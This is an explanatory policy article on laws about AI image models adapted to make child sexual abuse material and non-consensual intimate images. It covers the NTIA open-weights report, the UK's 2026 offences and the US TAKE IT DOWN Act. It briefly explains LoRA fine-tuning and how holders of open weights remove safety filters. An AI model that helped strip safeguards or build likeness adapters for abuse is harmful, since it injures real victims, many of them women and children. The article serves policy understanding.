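# Government regulation of AI models built to create sexual abuse images

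## Models adapted for abuse and the US decision of July 2024 not to restrict open weights

AI image models turn a written description into a picture. Some people adapt these models to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM, which here includes AI-generated images where the law treats them as such) or sexual images of real people who have not consented, a form of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). They then share or sell the adapted files. Governments have responded with measures aimed at the images, the models that produce them, and the online services that carry either. The United Kingdom enacted an offence covering the models in April 2026. The United States passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images that people report, and a European Union ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. Before these measures, in July 2024, a US government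 agency considered whether to restrict the publication of powerful AI models in general, and advised against it.

### Weights, add-on files and why nobody can recall them

An image model's output depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can refuse requests, filter output or ban customers. It gives up that control if it releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Users can then change the model and run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they do.

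People usually adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to make it good at one thing. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, gives the example of a user who wants better pictures of livestock and trains a model on photographs of cows. Retraining every weight takes a lot of computing power. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of that computation by freezing the original weights and training only a pair of thin matrices alongside each large one. For a layer with a 1,000 by 1,000 grid of weights, two strips of 1,000 by 8 contain 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The result is a small, easily shared add-on file that changes what the larger model produces. A hobbyist can make one with a home computer and a modest set of pictures.

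A model hub, a site such as Hugging Face or Civitai where users upload and download models, can delete its own copy of a model, but anyone who already has the file can still share it by other routes. One such route is BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer protocol designed to avoid control by any single party. Mistral AI used it to release one of its models, according to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). Some developers attach licence terms that forbid harmful uses, but these are hard to enforce because anyone with the file can pass it on.

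Safeguards are also hard to enforce on models with open weights. Users do trick closed models into producing forbidden output, but the company running the model can watch for this and respond. Someone who holds the weights can remove the filters entirely and, as NTIA points out, share the altered model with others.

Three sorts of model are in circulation, and the differences between them matter a good deal in the laws that followed. A general image model is made for advertising, animation or art, but a user can misuse it. A model with its safeguards removed will produce what the original refused to produce, but has no particular victim or subject. A model adapted for abuse has been trained to produce abusive output, such as sexual images of one named woman. The boundaries between these categories can blur. An add-on file that reproduces an actress's face may be used for fan art or for NCII,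 and the weights alone may not show which its maker intended. Evidence of purpose usually comes from the file's name, tags and description, and from the sample pictures that advertise it.

### What the Oxford researchers counted

Hawkins and colleagues studied the metadata of models on public hubs and, for ethical reasons, generated no images themselves. On Civitai, they collected every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" from the site's launch in November 2022 to the end of 2024. These 34,439 models had been downloaded 14,908,183 times, and four in five were LoRA add-on files. Uploads jumped after August 2024, when a new family of open image models called Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December 2024.

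"Celebrity" was a loose term. Uploaders had added an Instagram tag to 1,165 of the models, and one model depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The models came from 2,804 accounts. One account had uploaded 975 of them, and about half of the accounts had uploaded only one.

The number of these models built to make sexual images is harder to determine. Uploaders tagged 4,998 of them (14.5%) "sexy", but only 77 "nude" and 46 "nsfw", internet shorthand for explicit material. The low counts for explicit tags are weak evidence, because Civitai's rules forbid sexual depictions of real people, which gives uploaders a reason to avoid those tags.

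To find out whom the models depict, the researchers hand-labelled a separate sample of 15,349 variants of Flux and of Stable Diffusion, an older and very popular family. The sample came from both Civitai and Hugging Face and left out files that few people had downloaded. About 2,080 of the variants targeted an identifiable person (1,884 on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face), and 96% of that group depicted women. So did 97 of the 100 most downloaded models in the larger set of 34,439.

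The study measures the supply of models that copy a real person's likeness, an imperfect proxy for the amount of NCII. A downloaded file may yield no sexual images or thousands of them. Uploaders mistag their models, the same file can appear on both hubs, and the study does not capture private exchanges. The researchers found no model built to produce photorealistic minors and expect such material to circulate in more closed settings, though they also report Civitai's statement that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM. Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind, which develops image models, during the study. Even with these limits, the figures show that adapted models were not a rarity that only specialists could find.

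### The legal gap of 2024

Many countries already punished people for making or possessing CSAM, and a growing number punished people for sharing NCII, but it was usually legal to build, keep and give away the models that produced the images. Hawkins and colleagues describe the rules around the start of 2025. In the UK, the Online Safety Act prohibited sharing sexual deepfakes but not creating them. Several US states had legislated on AI-generated NCII, but no federal law prohibited generating it. The EU's AI Act required providers to mark synthetic media as such, and its Digital Services Act required platforms to have procedures for removing content when notified of it.

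Each of these duties applies to an image or its circulation. Someone who traded add-on files for making abuse images, but held no such images, could well have broken no law. The UK offence was the first attempt to close that gap.

### The NTIA report

In 2024 the US government examined AI models themselves, though it was mainly concerned with dangers other than sexual abuse images. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of "dual-use foundation models" whose weights are widely available, and to recommend policy. The department's NTIA asked for public comments in February 2024, received 332, and published its report on 30 July.

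To meet the order's definition, a model must be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), contain at least tens of billions of parameters (here, the weights), and be useful across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or public health or safety. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, mounting powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. A model that meets these criteria counts even if its developer has added safeguards. NTIA used 10 billion parameters as the threshold.

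NTIA judged whether open release was the problem by assessing marginal risk, which is the risk that publishing weights adds compared with closed models and existing technology. It counted a risk only if it met three conditions.

1. It differs in size between dual-use models with open weights and dual-use models with closed ones.
2. It is greater than the risk from non-AI technology, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
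3. It comes from future releases, over and above the weights already in public hands, because a restriction can do little about the latter.

This test produced uncertain results on most subjects. NTIA found that no current model, open or closed, helped would-be weapon makers more than the internet did, that the added danger of cyberattack was unclear, and that experts disagreed about disinformation.

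The agency was much firmer on CSAM and NCII. NTIA's *Societal Risks and Well-Being*, the web version of the relevant chapter, concludes that open models increase marginal risk over both closed models and older technology because they allow faster production in larger volumes. Making a realistic fake used to take time and skill with editing software, but with an open model, a set of images for fine-tuning is enough. The volume of images can overwhelm both the safety teams of online platforms and the police who process reports. NTIA notes that the sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed model, but states that open models generate most such content. It gives no figure for this.

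This finding does not fit well with the agency's own test. The image models that people were using for abuse in 2024 all fell outside the definition of a dual-use foundation model, so under the second condition the harm from them was part of the baseline risk that a dual-use model would have to exceed. Under the third condition, their being already public also counted against acting on them. NTIA acknowledged that it was extrapolating from smaller models. If the test is read strictly, the best-documented harm in the report could not affect its policy conclusions.

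### Why a size limit would miss these models

NTIA's *Policy Approaches* chapter argues against poorly designed restrictions. The models behind AI-generated CSAM and NCII are "well below the 10 billion parameter threshold", so a limit at that threshold would not cover them.

If Congress had banned publishing the weights of models above 10 billion parameters, the ban would have covered large language models, which write text, but none of the open image models then used for abuse. No open text-to-image model was that large in July 2024. The newest Stable Diffusion models had between 800 million and 8 billion parameters, and one model that NTIA identifies as capable of producing CSAM directly has 860 million.

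Lowering the threshold below 860 million parameters would cover a huge number of ordinary models with no connection to abuse, and it would still do nothing about copies on people's hard drives. Add-on files make the problem worse, because the part of the system adapted for abuse may be a tiny fraction of the whole. Parameter counts also quickly become outdated as a measure of ability. NTIA notes that the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a number of benchmarks.

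All of this is an argument against limits based on a model's size, but not against a rule based on what the model was made to do. NTIA allowed that targeted restrictions on certain classes of model might be less burdensome than broad ones, but the chapter does not develop the idea.

### Three options and the advice to wait

The first option in NTIA's chapter was to restrict weights through bans on wide distribution, export controls, licences or staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step. Restrictions would make it harder for malicious users to build on powerful models. They would also hamper outside scrutiny and safety research, might drive investment abroad, and would achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. The second option was to monitor risks by building up the government's ability to evaluate models, and to intervene when a specific risk became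 unacceptable. This would give the government more time and allow narrower measures, at some expense to the government and to the companies that must disclose information. The third was to accept openness or promote it, for example with subsidies and procurement rules. That would burden developers least, but it would leave the government poorly placed to understand or limit the risks.

NTIA concluded that the evidence was not sufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, and that the government should not restrict the wide availability of weights "at this time". It recommended a monitoring cycle of collecting evidence, comparing it with thresholds fixed in advance, and acting once a threshold was crossed. Action could include requiring AI platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites, which comes close to a duty on model hubs. But the agency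 also thought that the most effective measures would in many cases be downstream of the weights, and it mentioned better moderation of illegal or abusive content on online platforms, which is roughly the approach Congress took in 2025.

Supporters of open models mostly welcomed the report. New America's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024), a statement from the think tank's Open Technology Institute, praised the focus on marginal risk. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, said that many of the supposed justifications for restriction lacked concrete evidence, which is a fair reading of the chapters on weapons and cyberattacks but not of the pages on CSAM. From the New World's *Doomsday Isn't Coming, But Politicization Might Be* complained that the agency had listed three approaches and picked the middle one, as agency reports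 usually do, instead of advocating strongly for open source.

Comments sent to NTIA before it wrote its report made the case for tighter control. Thorn, a child-protection organisation, said that the use of open models to make CSAM was "already manifesting as a harm occurring today", with offenders sexualising innocent pictures of children to extort them. Anthony Barrett, another commenter NTIA cites, wanted developers to hold back weights until a period of limited access had passed without substantial harm. NTIA itself conceded that evidence of a danger may emerge only after a model is released, when nobody can withdraw it, and proposals like Barrett's respond to this problem.

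The objection is strong for CSAM, because it makes little sense to wait for evidence that already exists. But the proposed limits on future releases would not have helped much either, because capable image models were already on many private machines. The remaining option was to make it an offence to adapt, possess or supply a model for abuse, and neither side in this debate was arguing about that.

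Restricting open weights also raised a constitutional dispute, in which NTIA took no side. Several commenters told the agency that publishing weights is a form of speech under the First Amendment, as some courts have held for source code. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein had argued in April 2024 that there is no general right to distribute weights.

### US policy on open weights since 2025

In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had prompted the report's nonbinding recommendations. There was still no federal limit on publishing weights, as NTIA had advised, and the new administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models.

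Government testing returned in June 2026, when another executive order set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give federal officials early access to their most advanced models. On 5 August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) that open models would be exempt. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the scheme covered closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities, and that officials might review open ones later if their abilities improved sharply. Two years earlier, NTIA had recommended both auditing certain closed models, whose abilities give an early sign of what open ones will be able to do, and testing some dual-use models before their developers made the weights public.

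The exemption may not last. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), relaying a WIRED report, described plans to include open models once they reach the frontier. Outsiders could not check the wording because the White House, which had finalised the framework in August, had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan's *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (2026) noted that open-weight AI was not among the 15 technologies the White House listed in August as critical to national security.

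Whichever version of the scheme is adopted, officials will test only the most capable models for the ability to carry out cyberattacks, so they would never examine a small image model with an add-on file for making abuse images.

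## The UK offence, from the 2025 proposal to the 2026 Act

In February 2025 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, said it would criminalise creating, possessing or distributing AI tools designed to generate CSAM. Later that month the government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which included the offence. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, and section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds the offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 as section 46A. The offence depends on what somebody made or adapted a model to do, whereas NTIA had looked at how large and capable a model was. The offence can therefore cover a tiny add-on file while excluding a very large model.

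### The government's case

The government gave its reasons for the offence in a *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) on child sexual abuse material. UK law already covered AI-generated abuse images, but not the models used to make them. Offenders were training off-the-shelf models on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child, and selling the results to other offenders at a significant profit. The government argued that this harms real children, because the images often show existing victims or children the offender knows, and because offenders use them for grooming and blackmail. The growing volume of material could also make it harder to identify real victims.

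Most of the figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it. Its analysts assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos over 2024 and 2025. They identified 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, a rise of 26,385% on the previous year. That percentage is close to meaningless because it implies a base of only 13 videos in 2024. The count is still worrying, because the IWF went from identifying about one such video a month to more than nine a day.

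The trend was different for still images. The IWF found 4,512 in 2025 and 6,310 in the first half of 2026, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). If these counts are comparable with the total in the factsheet, the IWF must have found at least 7,000 images in 2024, so the number fell in 2025 before rising again. All these totals also depend on where analysts look and what the public reports to them.

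The factsheet's figures on severity also need care, because some of the labels seem to be swapped. It compares the 65% of AI videos in Category A, the most serious legal category, with 46% of non-AI *images*. It then compares the 33% of AI images in that category with 23% of non-AI *videos*.

None of these numbers is a count of models. The best evidence on models is one anonymous web page, which linked to adapted models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims of child sexual abuse. One page isn't enough to estimate the size of the trade, but it shows why a law limited to images was inadequate. Anyone with such a model can keep producing new pictures of a known victim after the police have deleted every old one.

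### What changed in Parliament

The 2026 Act kept the central proposal of February 2025, including the five-year maximum sentence. The main additions were a power to authorise testing, which ministers announced in November 2025, and a second offence covering tools that make fake intimate images.

*Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026) set out the government's amendments, including the second offence, on 23 February 2026, a year after the bill's introduction. The ministers were responding in part to Baroness Bertin, who had proposed a ban on "nudification" tools at an earlier stage. They described their changes to the CSAM clauses as technical. These changes clarified how the offence applied to each kind of conduct and replaced "actual knowledge" with "knowing".

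The Act also extends an existing UK offence to cover guides to generating abuse images with AI. Since 2015 it had been a crime to possess advice on sexually abusing children, but the definition left out computer-made images that look like photographs, so it probably did not cover these guides. The IWF had found two of them in the spring of 2023.

### What section 46A prohibits

It is an offence to make or adapt a thing for creating CSA images or "facilitating" their creation. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing, which the Act calls a CSA image-generator. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the person produced an image or, in the case of an offer, that a file changed hands.

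Training a model on abuse images usually involves possessing them, which was already a crime. The new offence therefore makes the most difference for people who buy, sell or collect finished models, and for people who use innocent photographs of a child to train a model to generate abuse images.

The word "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. Model weights and add-on files are information in electronic form. The reference to a service covers someone who sells access to a model on a server without handing over a file. Section 46A doesn't mention artificial intelligence or set a threshold for size or computing power.

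The Act borrows two existing definitions for the images. The first covers indecent photographs of children and "pseudo-photographs", images that look like photographs however they were made. The second covers "prohibited images", a category from a 2009 law that includes some pornographic drawings and cartoons of children. A model that produces only cartoons can therefore be a CSA image-generator.

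The maximum sentence is five years in prison. An offender sentenced to at least 12 months also becomes subject to the notification rules commonly known as the sex offenders register. The offence covers acts committed abroad by British nationals and companies, and according to the factsheet, it will apply throughout the UK.

When a company commits the offence, any director, manager or similar officer who consented to it or connived in it is guilty too. The law firm Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) explains that a separate provision, section 250, now makes a company liable for any crime that a senior manager commits while acting within their actual or apparent authority.

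### Defences and the power to authorise testing

The Act gives ordinary defendants two defences, which they have to prove. The first applies only to possession and covers someone who received a CSA image-generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The second covers someone who possessed, supplied or offered a generator without knowing or having cause to suspect what it was. Neither defence is available to a person accused of making or adapting one.

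The phrase "cause to suspect" narrows the second defence. A hobbyist who downloads thousands of add-on files might not know what one of them does. But if the file's name or sample pictures made its purpose obvious, the hobbyist would still have had cause to suspect, and the defence would probably fail.

Section 46B adds defences for people who handle these tools as part of their work:

- anyone acting to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for the purposes of criminal proceedings, anywhere in the world;
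- members of the Security Service (MI5), the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, when carrying out their agency's functions;
- staff of Ofcom, the communications regulator, and people assisting it, when carrying out its online safety functions.

The section also exempts internet services under certain conditions. Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act* describes the exceptions and defences as limited. There is no general defence for academic research, journalism or safety work at an AI company. A researcher could argue that studying these models helps to prevent crime, but would have to prove it in court and would risk prison if the argument failed.

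This creates a problem for developers trying to make their models safer. The most direct way to test whether a model can produce CSAM is to prompt it for some, and if it produces any, the tester has made an illegal image. The Act therefore lets the Secretary of State permit relevant organisations to possess CSA image-generators for an appropriate purpose, such as testing what models can do in order to prevent future crime. When ministers announced the power, they mentioned AI developers and child-protection bodies such as the IWF as possible testers.

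The power allows testing but does not require it. The NSPCC, a children's charity, argued in November 2025 that testing should be compulsory for developers. This criticism is serious because the companies least interested in safety are the least likely to ask for permission. Compulsory testing would still have little effect on someone who adapts an open-weight model at home.

### Does the offence reach AI developers?

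The government says in the factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and targets offenders who optimise models for making CSAM. The Act contains no exemption for developers. Whether the assurance holds depends on how courts read the words "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of, CSA images".

The offence applies only if somebody made or adapted the thing *for* facilitating the creation of abuse images. On the natural reading, it isn't enough that a model can produce CSAM, or that its developer knows a few users will misuse it. Without the purpose requirement, "facilitating" would be very broad, because any good image model makes abuse images easier to create, and so does a fast graphics card.

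A general image model should therefore fall outside the offence. Its developer made it for illustration or advertising, and a person who uses it unaltered to produce abuse images commits the older offences covering those images. This is probably true even of the model that NTIA identified in 2024 as capable of producing CSAM directly. The developer's position would be weaker if it marketed the model to offenders or designed a new version around what they wanted.

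The offence most clearly covers an add-on file trained on abuse images to produce more of them. The word "facilitating" matters here because an add-on file creates nothing until somebody loads it into a larger model. Without that word, a defendant could argue that the file alone was not a tool for creating images. A file trained on ordinary photographs of one child is harder to judge, because a parent might make one for a picture book. Prosecutors would need other evidence of its purpose, such as messages between buyer and seller.

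The Act is difficult to apply to a general model whose safeguards someone has removed. That person may have wanted legal adult pornography, violent scenes for a horror film, or just a model that never refuses. The offence plainly applies if they advertised the altered model for making CSAM, but it is uncertain whether it applies if they only described the model as "uncensored" when releasing it. The Act does not require abuse to be the sole or main purpose, so a prosecutor could argue that it was one of several. The defence would reply that making a model that allows everything is different from adapting one for a particular crime.

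The answer also affects everyone who downloads such a model. If a court decided that the maker had adapted it for creating CSA images, each person with a copy would possess a CSA image-generator, and would have to prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect that it was one.

Parliament could have settled more of this in the text. In the same Act, the offence of running an online service to facilitate child sexual abuse expressly requires intention, and the offence on intimate-image tools depends on what a reasonable person would think. Section 46A has neither test. English courts usually presume that a serious crime requires a guilty mind, which should protect a developer who never meant to help offenders. The government's assurance is therefore probably right about companies that make general models and keep reasonable safeguards on them. Hobbyists who remove those safeguards and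 publish the result can rely on it much less.

### The offence on intimate-image generators

Section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 deals with tools that make fake intimate images, including "nudification" apps that turn an ordinary photograph into a nude one. It adds sections 66I to 66L to the Sexual Offences Act and takes its definition of a fake intimate image from an existing offence about pictures of adults.

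Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply such a tool is now a crime in England and Wales, with a maximum sentence of three years. Possession is not an offence, so someone who downloads a nudification app and never uses it has not broken this law. The purpose test is also easier for prosecutors, who need only show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant made or supplied the tool for generating these images.

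Hanson and Levitt wrote that the offence would cover apps, websites, AI models and bots, whether or not the people in the pictures had consented. Consent is relevant only to a defence, which requires the accused to prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to stop anyone using the tool to make images of a person without that person's consent. The Act doesn't list the steps. The operator of a closed service could check users' identities, ask for proof of consent and block suspicious requests. The maker of an open-weight model can do none of this once people have downloaded the file, so the defence will be much harder to use for open models.

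Many of the files that Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai would be borderline. A reasonable person would probably see a file whose uploader tagged it "nude" as an intimate-image generator, but probably not an add-on file that copies an actress's face and has ordinary portraits as its samples. The much larger group tagged "sexy" falls somewhere between the two.

Section 99 does not cover people who use these tools. A person who uses one to make a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent commits a different offence, which Parliament created in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Kingsley Napley's statement that the 2026 Act targets the tools' creators "as well as those who use them for sexual offending" is therefore misleading as a description of section 99.

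DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces, advises officers to secure devices, account details and metadata early because people can create, alter, share and delete this material very fast. The Home Office followed with non-statutory guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on 15 October 2026. It is addressed to chief officers and to the heads of the transport, defence and nuclear police, and covers sections 66I to 66L but not section 46A.

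### Which offences are in force

The offence on intimate-image generators has been in force since 29 June 2026. DWF explained in July that only some of the Act took effect on that date and that the rest would follow in stages. Kingsley Napley had written in May that the whole Act would take effect then.

The CSA image-generator offence, in section 72, was not in the first group. Under section 255 of the Act, most provisions begin on a day that the Secretary of State chooses, and section 72 does not start automatically. The official text of Part 5 still marked it as "prospective", meaning not in force, on 25 August 2026. Ministers had made a third set of commencement regulations by mid-October, and the Act's official contents page listed another instrument, for section 242, in early November, so the status of section 72 may have changed since August.

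Prosecutors cannot use section 46A against someone for making or selling a model before the section takes effect, although they can still charge that person over any illegal images. But because possession continues, anyone who acquired a CSA image-generator earlier and still has it on the day section 72 takes effect will be committing the offence from that day, unless one of the defences applies.

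## The US TAKE IT DOWN Act and its duty to remove images

While UK ministers were drafting an offence about AI models, the US Congress passed a law about images, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The Senate passed it in February 2025 and the House in April, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. One part, which took effect at once, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent. The other part gave online platforms a year to set up a process for removing such images on request, and has applied since 19 May 2026.

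### The crime of publishing

The Act covers real images and what it calls "digital forgeries". A digital forgery is an intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered with AI or other software, that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one. An obvious cartoon is therefore outside the offence. The Act takes its definition of "intimate" from a 2022 federal law, which broadly requires nudity or sexual conduct, so a fake picture of a colleague in a bikini doesn't count, even if it is humiliating.

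When a forgery shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant used an online service to publish it knowingly, and that:

- the person shown did not consent to its publication;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
- the content is not a matter of public concern;
- the defendant intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause psychological, financial, reputational or other harm.

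For a real image of an adult, the first condition is instead that the defendant knew, or should have known, that the person could reasonably expect privacy when someone took or obtained the picture. Agreeing to pose for a photograph, or sending it to one partner, does not count as consent to its publication.

For images of minors, prosecutors must prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. They don't have to prove harm or a lack of consent. The offence excludes anything that already counts as child pornography (the term in US statutes) or as an obscene depiction of child abuse, because older laws punish those far more heavily. It mainly adds protection against nude images that are not sexually explicit enough for those laws.

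The maximum sentence for publishing is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish a real image carries the same maximums. The maximums for threats involving a forgery are 18 months and 30 months.

### The 48-hour duty

The second part applies to "covered platforms", which are websites, apps and other online services that are open to the public and either primarily provide a forum for users' content, such as messages, videos, images or games, or publish or host non-consensual intimate images in the regular course of business. The Act excludes broadband providers, email, and sites that mostly carry material chosen by the operator, such as a newspaper with a comment section. It does not exclude messaging, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces this part, lists messaging apps among the services covered.

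The person in the image, or someone authorised to act for them, must sign the removal request, say where the image is, state a good-faith belief that it is not consensual, and give contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies". The Act protects platforms from legal claims for removing lawful material by mistake if they acted in good faith on facts that made unlawful publication apparent. Failing to comply reasonably can cost a platform up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC can usually act only against businesses, but Congress extended its powers under this Act to non-profit organisations.

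The Act's duty to remove images covers more than its criminal offense does. An intimate image qualifies for removal if it was published without the subject's consent, regardless of harm. The removal rules also omit the exception for matters of public concern, which protects publishers from prosecution.

The duty is also narrow when applied to AI images. Sites can find identical files by hashing, which reduces each file to a short digital fingerprint, and the National Law Review notes that the FTC has recommended the technique. But a cropped copy is no longer identical, so hashing can miss it. Removing an image also leaves any AI model of the victim intact, so she has to find and report each new picture made with it.

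### Enforcement up to December 2026

Shortly before the deadline, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, Discord and X, to remind them of their obligations. On 19 May the agency opened a website where people can complain about platforms that ignore valid removal requests or have no process for making them (FTC, 2026).

A day later, the FTC (2026) sent warning letters to 12 companies offering nudification services. It wrote that it had reason to believe each ran a covered platform and had failed to give people a way to request removal, but it made no formal finding. The FTC objected mainly to the missing removal process. A nudification site that added a form and honoured every request would meet the removal duty even if it kept selling fake nudes. If the site sent each picture only to the customer and published nothing, the victim would have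 nothing on the site to report.

In late September the FTC was still promoting its complaint site in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). No FTC lawsuit or fine against a platform under the Act appears to have become public by early December.

Criminal cases have moved faster. The Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* announced what prosecutors believe was the first conviction, on 7 April 2026. James Strahler of Ohio had harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025, and had sent one victim's co-workers AI-made pornographic videos of her. He had also posted AI-generated sexual images of local boys. (Court Watch, a newsletter about court records, dates the plea to 14 July, but the House sponsor of the Act was already celebrating it on 8 April.)

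*First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that a judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years in September. The new law can account for at most two of those years, the maximum for the one count of publishing forgeries of adults to which he pleaded guilty. The rest is for cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child abuse, to which he also pleaded guilty. The Act could apply only to what he published after 19 May 2025, a few weeks before his arrest.

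In May 2026 the Department of Justice announced two more arrests, in New York, over deepfake pornography. In June it seized websites that had published fake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026).

The early cases may not be typical. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) cites Court Watch's observation that all three prosecutions Court Watch examined involved abusers with several victims. Court Watch doubted that the Act would do as much about a single ex-boyfriend or classmate while nudification models remained available. Federal prosecutors have limited time and little reason to take on a case with one victim and one image when the maximum sentence is two years.

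### Objections to the removal duty

Most criticism of the Act concerns the 48-hour rule. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that nonconsensual intimate imagery is a serious and gendered harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, also opposed the Act.

Critics expect people to file false reports against lawful material, such as consensual pornography, sex education or an embarrassing news photograph. US copyright law has a similar removal system, but senders must make part of the notice under penalty of perjury and may have to pay damages if they knowingly misrepresent the facts. The uploader can also file a counter-notice asking the site to restore the material. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has none of these protections. Because it shields platforms that remove too much and lets those that remove too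 little be fined, a cautious company will delete reported material before checking whether the report is valid.

Supporters emphasised speed. The families of two high school students asked Congress to act after classmates made fake nudes of the students in 2023. For victims like them, a dispute procedure could leave the picture circulating for days. Senator Ted Cruz, who introduced the bill, pointed to the reasonable-person test as a safeguard for lawful speech, but that test governs what counts as a forgery and does not address false claims that a real image is non-consensual. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a victims' advocacy group that had campaigned for years for a federal crime, welcomed the criminal part but warned that the removal part lacked safeguards against false complaints. Congress could have met much of this objection by letting uploaders contest a removal while the image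 stayed down.

The duty also poses a problem for end-to-end encrypted services, where only the sender and recipient can read a message, so the operator cannot inspect a reported image or search for copies. The EFF feared that such services would weaken their encryption or start scanning messages on users' phones. The best answer to this concern is the statute's wording, which covers images "published" on a platform and "known" copies, and requires only reasonable compliance. On that reading, a company need not remove what it can't see. But Congress exempted email by name and not private messaging, and the FTC's guidance offers encrypted services no reassurance.

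The last objection is that an administration could enforce the Act against its critics and spare its friends. Trump gave some reason for this fear in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the bill for himself because nobody was treated worse online. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative added that platforms close to the administration might feel free to ignore victims. Ferguson replied, in the release that the FTC (2026) issued with the nudification letters, that platforms "no longer have any excuses". X, owned by Trump's ally Elon Musk, received the same reminder as its competitors, which is mild evidence of even-handedness. There will be no better evidence until the agency brings cases.

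### No offence for the model

The offences in the Act are to "knowingly publish" an intimate depiction or a digital forgery of an identifiable individual, and to threaten to do so. Software and AI appear only in the definition of a forgery, as ways of making one. Making a forgery and keeping it is not an offence under the Act, and neither is training, possessing, giving away or selling the model that made it.

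Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 AI models on his phone, according to the Department of Justice, but having them was not among his crimes. Under the UK Act, prosecutors could have asked what each model was made for and who had supplied it.

The US Act comes closest to regulating the models themselves in its forfeiture clause, under which a convicted person loses any personal property used to commit the offence. That could include the phone or computer that holds the models, but forfeiture removes only one copy, after the harm is done. Prosecutors could also charge a supplier under the general law on aiding and abetting, if they could prove that the supplier meant to help with a crime that somebody went on to commit. That intent would be difficult to prove against a person who uploads a model for strangers to download.

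Federal law on child abuse images is much harsher but has the same focus. It punishes people for producing, distributing or possessing the images, including altered pictures of identifiable children. A separate statute covers obscene images of child abuse even when no real child appears in them, but an appeals court limited it in August 2026. *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by the child-protection group PACT, describes the case of Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man accused of modifying the open image model Stable Diffusion and generating thousands of realistic abuse images. The Seventh Circuit held unanimously that the First Amendment protects possession of such images at home if they depict no particular child.

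According to LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the judges relied on two Supreme Court decisions. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects the private possession of obscene material at home, and *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) struck down a ban on "virtual" child pornography made without real children. Anderegg still faces charges of producing and distributing the images and of sending them to a minor.

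The ruling binds federal courts in only three states, and possessing images of real children remains illegal. In September a Utah man received a five-year prison sentence for possessing digitally altered abuse images, according to the Department of Justice's *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years’ Imprisonment* (2026). But the ruling would complicate attempts to copy the UK's possession offence. If the Constitution protects keeping certain images at home, a defendant will argue that it also protects keeping a model that produces only those images. The argument is weaker for a model trained on photographs of real victims, and weaker still for someone who sells models.

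### State laws aimed at the tools

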